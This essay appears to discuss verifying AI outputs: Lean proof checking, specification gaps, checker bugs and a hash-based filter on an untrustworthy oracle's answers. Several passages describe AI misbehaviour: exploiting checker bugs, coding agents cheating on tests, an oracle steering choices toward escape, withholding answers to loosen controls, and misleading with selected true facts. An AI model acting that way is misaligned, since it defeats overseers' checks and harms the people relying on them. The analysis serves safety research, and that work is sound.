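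Checking an output isn't always easier than producing it. One test can show that a particular one of 1,024 compounds works, but showing that none of them works requires testing all 1,024.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take about 24 years of full-time work.

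Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
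4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of those checkers took just under 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running separate checks on all 175,187 files and finding no errors. Five days after the release, Claude and a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too.

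There is no such test for prose. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released the code, somebody else posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human in the ordinary way. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. But if they had found no problems, the draft could still have contained some.

Even here the AI's output needed some confinement. Compiling a Lean project can run code in the project, which could in theory delete the user's files. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes compiling an earlier AI-written proof inside a sandbox for this reason. For the Riemann hypothesis, the final checks ran on an exported copy of the proof that contained no code to run.

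### Seeds that anyone can recompute

A check doesn't have to be a proof. Elliptic curves are equations that much of the internet uses to sign and encrypt data. A US standard from 2000 lists curves, most of them derived from 160-bit numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected a trick. If the agency had known of a weakness that affected one curve in a billion, it could have tried billions of seeds until it got a weak curve.

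Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that a Claude model had worked out where the curves' seeds came from. The agency had produced them with an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock. People had spent years on a rumour that they came from a joke about giving two employees a raise.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure in another programming language to verify this, and anyone else can do the same. The clock times fall in 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. There are about 10^48 possible seeds, so nobody could match the published ones this way by luck.

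The recomputation shows where the seeds came from, but not everything about how the agency chose them. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. The agency could also have tried different start times. But 63 million start times and a choice between two candidates would have given it only about 27 bits of freedom per curve. To find a weak curve this way, the agency would have needed a hidden weakness that affects at least about one curve in 100 million. Before Claude's discovery, the only known limit on the agency's choice was how many seeds it could test.

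### People also want to understand

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis confirms that the hypothesis is true, which most mathematicians already believed. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

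第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the reasoning of 25 Fields medallists. They see solving problems as a way to reach conceptual understanding and a rough measure of it. Somebody who solves a famous problem has usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. The medallists warned that producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster might destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

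Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians already accept proofs thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may take a community of mathematicians, as it sometimes does with human proofs.

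Both sides therefore expect people to want an explanation, and an explanation is free text. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide rests on thirteen hypotheses that it states but doesn't yet prove. Lean has checked the theorem, but no program can check whether such a guide describes the proof correctly.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not correspond to the formal proof in Lean that accompanied it. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can change the argument without saying so. The formal theorem is still proved, but a reader of the written version may learn a mistake. Bastounis et al. also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation in general,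 because mathematical prose is ambiguous.

A bad explanation wastes a mathematician's time, but it could do much more damage when a doctor wants to know whom a drug might harm. Asking for the explanation also reopens the channel that the check had made safe.

### Saying what was meant

A specification precisely states the requirements an output must meet. A checker can only test an output against the specification, so somebody has to make sure the specification is the right one.

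It is easy to write a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a system can prove it and people may think it has proved something stronger. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but anyone who saw only that it had passed could easily have assumed so.

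The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have altered the statement to fit the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (pengowray) shows that two short files out of the 175,187 contain the whole claim. By contrast, to learn what a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups establishes, one has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

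Specifications for practical work also leave things out. Suppose a hospital asks for dosing software with a proof that it never delivers more than ten units. Software that never delivers anything meets that specification. The hospital can add a minimum dose, but the software might then deliver it at the wrong time of day. Each addition closes only a gap that somebody has thought of. Lampson's programs could return the right answer and still leak the customer's data through the load on the machine, because the specification covered only the answer.

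### Flaws in the checker

In July 2026, Lean accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar, working with AI, had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the kernel bug was reported.

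If two checkers each had a one-in-1,000 chance of accepting a given false proof, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it one time in a million. That figure covers only accidental errors. A capable system trying to get a false proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits both, as the Collatz file did.

Two days before de Moura's account, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checkers add little. Paulson, who knows the history of these programs well, could not name one case in which such a checker had caught an error that got past a main kernel. De Moura's account contains some evidence against this view. An OpenAI model specialising in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers are therefore useful if people keep them up to date.

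A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Breitner's first design, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026), had the checker justify every step in a simpler logical system, which made it too slow for practical use. In the later design, con-leche, Claude wrote the checker and proved once, in advance, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on the whole of Mathlib, so in this case the extra safety did not slow the checker down.

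The proof about con-leche still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the official kernel checked the proof correctly. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also contain bugs, so Breitner used AI to write a second version of con-leche in another language, with a different compiler. The final certification of the Riemann hypothesis used both versions. For a false proof to get through, all of these assumptions would have to fail in a coordinated way.

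Breitner has not seen an AI exploit such a bug without being asked to. But coding agents have cheated on programming tests, and a proof checker is also a test, with a much larger reward for cheating.

### Software and physical designs

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending this approach from theorems to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their design needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world and a specification of the outcomes to avoid. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. When certainty isn't possible, the proof can instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

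A proof about an insulin pump's software can show that the program never orders more than ten units. A proof that the patient never receives more than ten units needs a world model that also covers the motor, the valve and the tubing. A proof that the patient's blood sugar stays within safe limits needs a model that covers meals, exercise and illness too. Each claim is more valuable than the one before it, but depends on a less certain model.

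Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a hospital or a virus only as far as the symbols describe them accurately. Nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and even with such a model, nobody could measure a patient precisely enough to use it. A correct proof about a machine stops applying if somebody tampers with the machine or a part wears out, so people have to keep inspecting the machine.

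Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models, for example to calculate the load on a bridge, and that critics can at least examine an explicit model for flaws. This is a good reply for bridges, which engineers understand well and build with generous safety margins. It is weaker for a drug or an economy, where critics may not know what the model leaves out either.

Progress since 2024 has been fastest where the proof needs no model of the world. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked the language models of the time to write programs together with proofs that they met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose. A year later Claude, under heavy supervision, wrote con-leche and proved it correct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside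 £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to do the same for physical systems such as power grids. Physical systems remain the harder part of the proposal, because better proofs do not make a world model more accurate.

### Limiting the choice among valid answers

Even if the specification and the checker are both perfect, the AI system can still choose among all the answers that pass. If 2^100 programs meet the hospital's specification, an untrustworthy oracle can pick one that also serves its own purposes.

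In 2024, Fischer proposed a way to take away most of that choice. Let S be the set of acceptable answers, meaning those that pass the check, and let D be the subset of S that is dangerous. Fischer assumes that D is much smaller than S, because an answer that secretly serves a second goal has to satisfy many more conditions than one that only does its job. The operators then add a condition that has nothing to do with the task:

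1. They choose a number *m* and draw a random hash function, a formula that turns any answer into a whole number from 0 to *m* − 1.
2. They ask the oracle for an answer that passes the check and has a hash of 0.
3. They verify both conditions and discard any answer that fails either.

Each answer has a 1 in *m* chance of having a hash of 0. The probability that at least one dangerous answer survives can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances, so

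probability that any dangerous answer survives ≤ |D| / *m*,

where |D| is the number of dangerous answers. On average, |S| / *m* acceptable answers survive.

Suppose |S| = 2^100, |D| = 2^20 and *m* = 2^40. The risk is at most 2^20 / 2^40 = 2^−20, or about one in a million. About 2^100 / 2^40 = 2^60 acceptable answers survive, or roughly a billion billion. With a suitable family of hash functions, the chance that none survives is below *m* / |S|, which here is 2^−60.

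The limit holds however intelligent the oracle is, because the random draw determines which answers survive before the oracle starts searching. The limit on the total risk rises with each question, since the operators have to draw a new function every time. After 1,000 questions like this one, the total risk could be about one in 1,000.

The condition also makes the oracle's work harder. If it can only write acceptable programs until one happens to have the right hash, it will need about a trillion attempts. Fischer suggests using simple hash functions and telling the oracle which one applies, so that it can aim for a hash of 0 directly. It is unclear how well this would work for a long program.

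### One answer in many versions

The size of D depends on how many ways the same design can be written. Suppose a program contains 40 places where the oracle can use either of two names without changing what the program does. Every dangerous design then has 2^40 versions, and |D| grows from 2^20 to 2^60. With *m* still at 2^40, the limit on the risk is 2^60 / 2^40 = 2^20, which is far above 1 and so rules nothing out. The oracle can pick one dangerous design and change the names until the hash is 0.

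S grows too, so operators could get back to one in a million by raising *m* to 2^80. But they would have to know how many extra versions there were, and dangerous designs might have more of them than safe ones.

It is safer to put every answer into a standard form before hashing it. A simple program could delete the comments, rename the variables in a fixed order and give the code a standard layout. All 2^40 versions would then have the same hash. This is fairly easy for molecules, because chemists already use software that gives each structure a single standard name. It can only partly work for programs, because no method can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing.

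### Gwern's objections

Gwern objected that a plan can be dangerous without being cunning. Suppose researchers ask an oracle for a plan to search for cancer drugs on rented computers. The plan contains everything the search needs and nothing suspicious, but it leaves a database with its default password because nobody asked the oracle to address security. Strangers find the database within hours and copy the oracle from it.

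In such cases D isn't a tiny part of S. If half of the acceptable plans leave something unlocked, |D| is 2^99, and a filter strict enough to remove all of those plans would almost certainly remove every other plan too.

Fischer replied that this is a different and easier problem. It is ordinary security against other people and accidents, which people can provide by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and running the plan on another machine. The hash is supposed to remove an intelligent adversary from the plan, which would be worth a lot even if careless mistakes remained. Gwern answered that sensible people wouldn't have connected language models to the internet either. Fischer agreed that the method doesn't prevent that kind of carelessness. Since 2024, developers have mostly behaved as Gwern expected, and the Hugging Face incident was one result.

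Gwern's other example gives the oracle one bit of influence. Two databases would suit the plan equally well, but one has a history of weak default security. An oracle trying to escape chooses the weaker one every time and gives truthful reasons, such as its flexibility. A commenter replied that an oracle left with two acceptable plans can choose between them but can't pick which decision it gets to make, and Fischer agreed.

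The arithmetic partly supports both sides. Suppose that half of all acceptable plans use the weaker database and that the hash leaves two plans at random. The chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. The oracle can therefore raise the probability of a weak database from 50% to 75%, which is well short of control. But in the worked example 2^60 plans survive, and about half of them use the weaker database, so the oracle can choose one of those. A filter strict enough to remove rare dangers can therefore still leave the oracle free to choose a common one.

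Operators could raise *m* until only about two plans survive on average. But with a fully random hash, there would then be a 14% chance that no plan survived, in which case the oracle could honestly return nothing.

### An oracle that withholds answers

Operators who get no answer may conclude that the condition was too strict and try again with a smaller *m*. An oracle whose goals favor giving a dangerous answer can encourage this by returning nothing even when it has found an answer.

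| *m* | Limit on the risk when \|D\| = 2^20 |
|---|---|
| 2^40 | About one in a million |
| 2^30 | About one in 1,000 |
| 2^25 | About one in 32 |
| 2^20 | No limit |

In the discussion of the method, one commenter suggested starting with a huge *m* and lowering it slowly until an answer appeared. Fischer warned that this is quite dangerous if the oracle is withholding answers. Fischer instead suggested putting the question to several different oracles, and scrapping or retraining any that fails to find an answer another one finds. This doesn't work if every sufficiently capable oracle adopts the same strategy of staying silent.

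Operators can use these numbers to help expose a silent oracle. If they have good reason to think that 2^60 answers survive, "nothing found" means either that the oracle isn't capable enough or that it is lying, and neither is a reason to lower *m*. But their estimate of |S| may be wrong. Fischer proposes estimating |S| from similar problems with known solutions, but acknowledges that it is not clear how to choose *m* in practice.

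The method also depends on D being small, and another commenter doubted that it is for the most ambitious tasks. If somebody asks for a technology powerful enough to change the course of history, nearly every working design might let its owner take over the world. A hash can't separate useful designs from dangerous ones if the same designs are both. Fischer accepts a version of this objection and limits the method to goals that an oracle could achieve without first gaining power or escaping. Dosing software and proofs of theorems fit that description, but a plan to end all wars probably doesn't.

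### Which work has a checker

| Kind of work | Best available check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker tests every step | The formal statement may not say what people meant, and the written explanation goes unchecked |
| Code | Tests, or a proof that the program meets a specification | The specification may leave something out |
| Drug design | Laboratory tests, then trials on patients | Harms that are rare, slow or unexpected |
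| Policy advice | People can verify the facts and the arithmetic | Nearly everything that makes the advice good or bad |

Checks in the first two rows are both fast and strong. A proof checker takes minutes of computing time and stays reliable after 50 prompts, so developers have much less reason to drop it than to drop a human reviewer. But most commercial code still has no formal specification, and tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down. Much paid work has no automatic check, which is why the Remote Labor Index relies on human judges.

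Drug trials are slower and prove less. Suppose 3,000 patients take an AI-designed molecule and none of them suffers a particular side effect. The trial rules out rates above about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If a million people then take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could still suffer that effect. A trial also can't reveal harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. People already accept these limits for drugs that human chemists design, and trials work tolerably well for those drugs because the chemists aren't trying to get a harmful one through. An untrustworthy AI system that knew how trials worked could choose a molecule whose harm they would miss.

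Policy advice can hardly be checked. A government that asks how to reorganise its banks can try only one plan at a time, has no second country for comparison, and may wait ten years for a result that people will still argue about. Its citizens don't agree on what a good result would be, so nobody can write a specification to check the advice against. Officials can verify each fact in the advice, but an adviser can mislead them using only true statements by choosing which ones to include.
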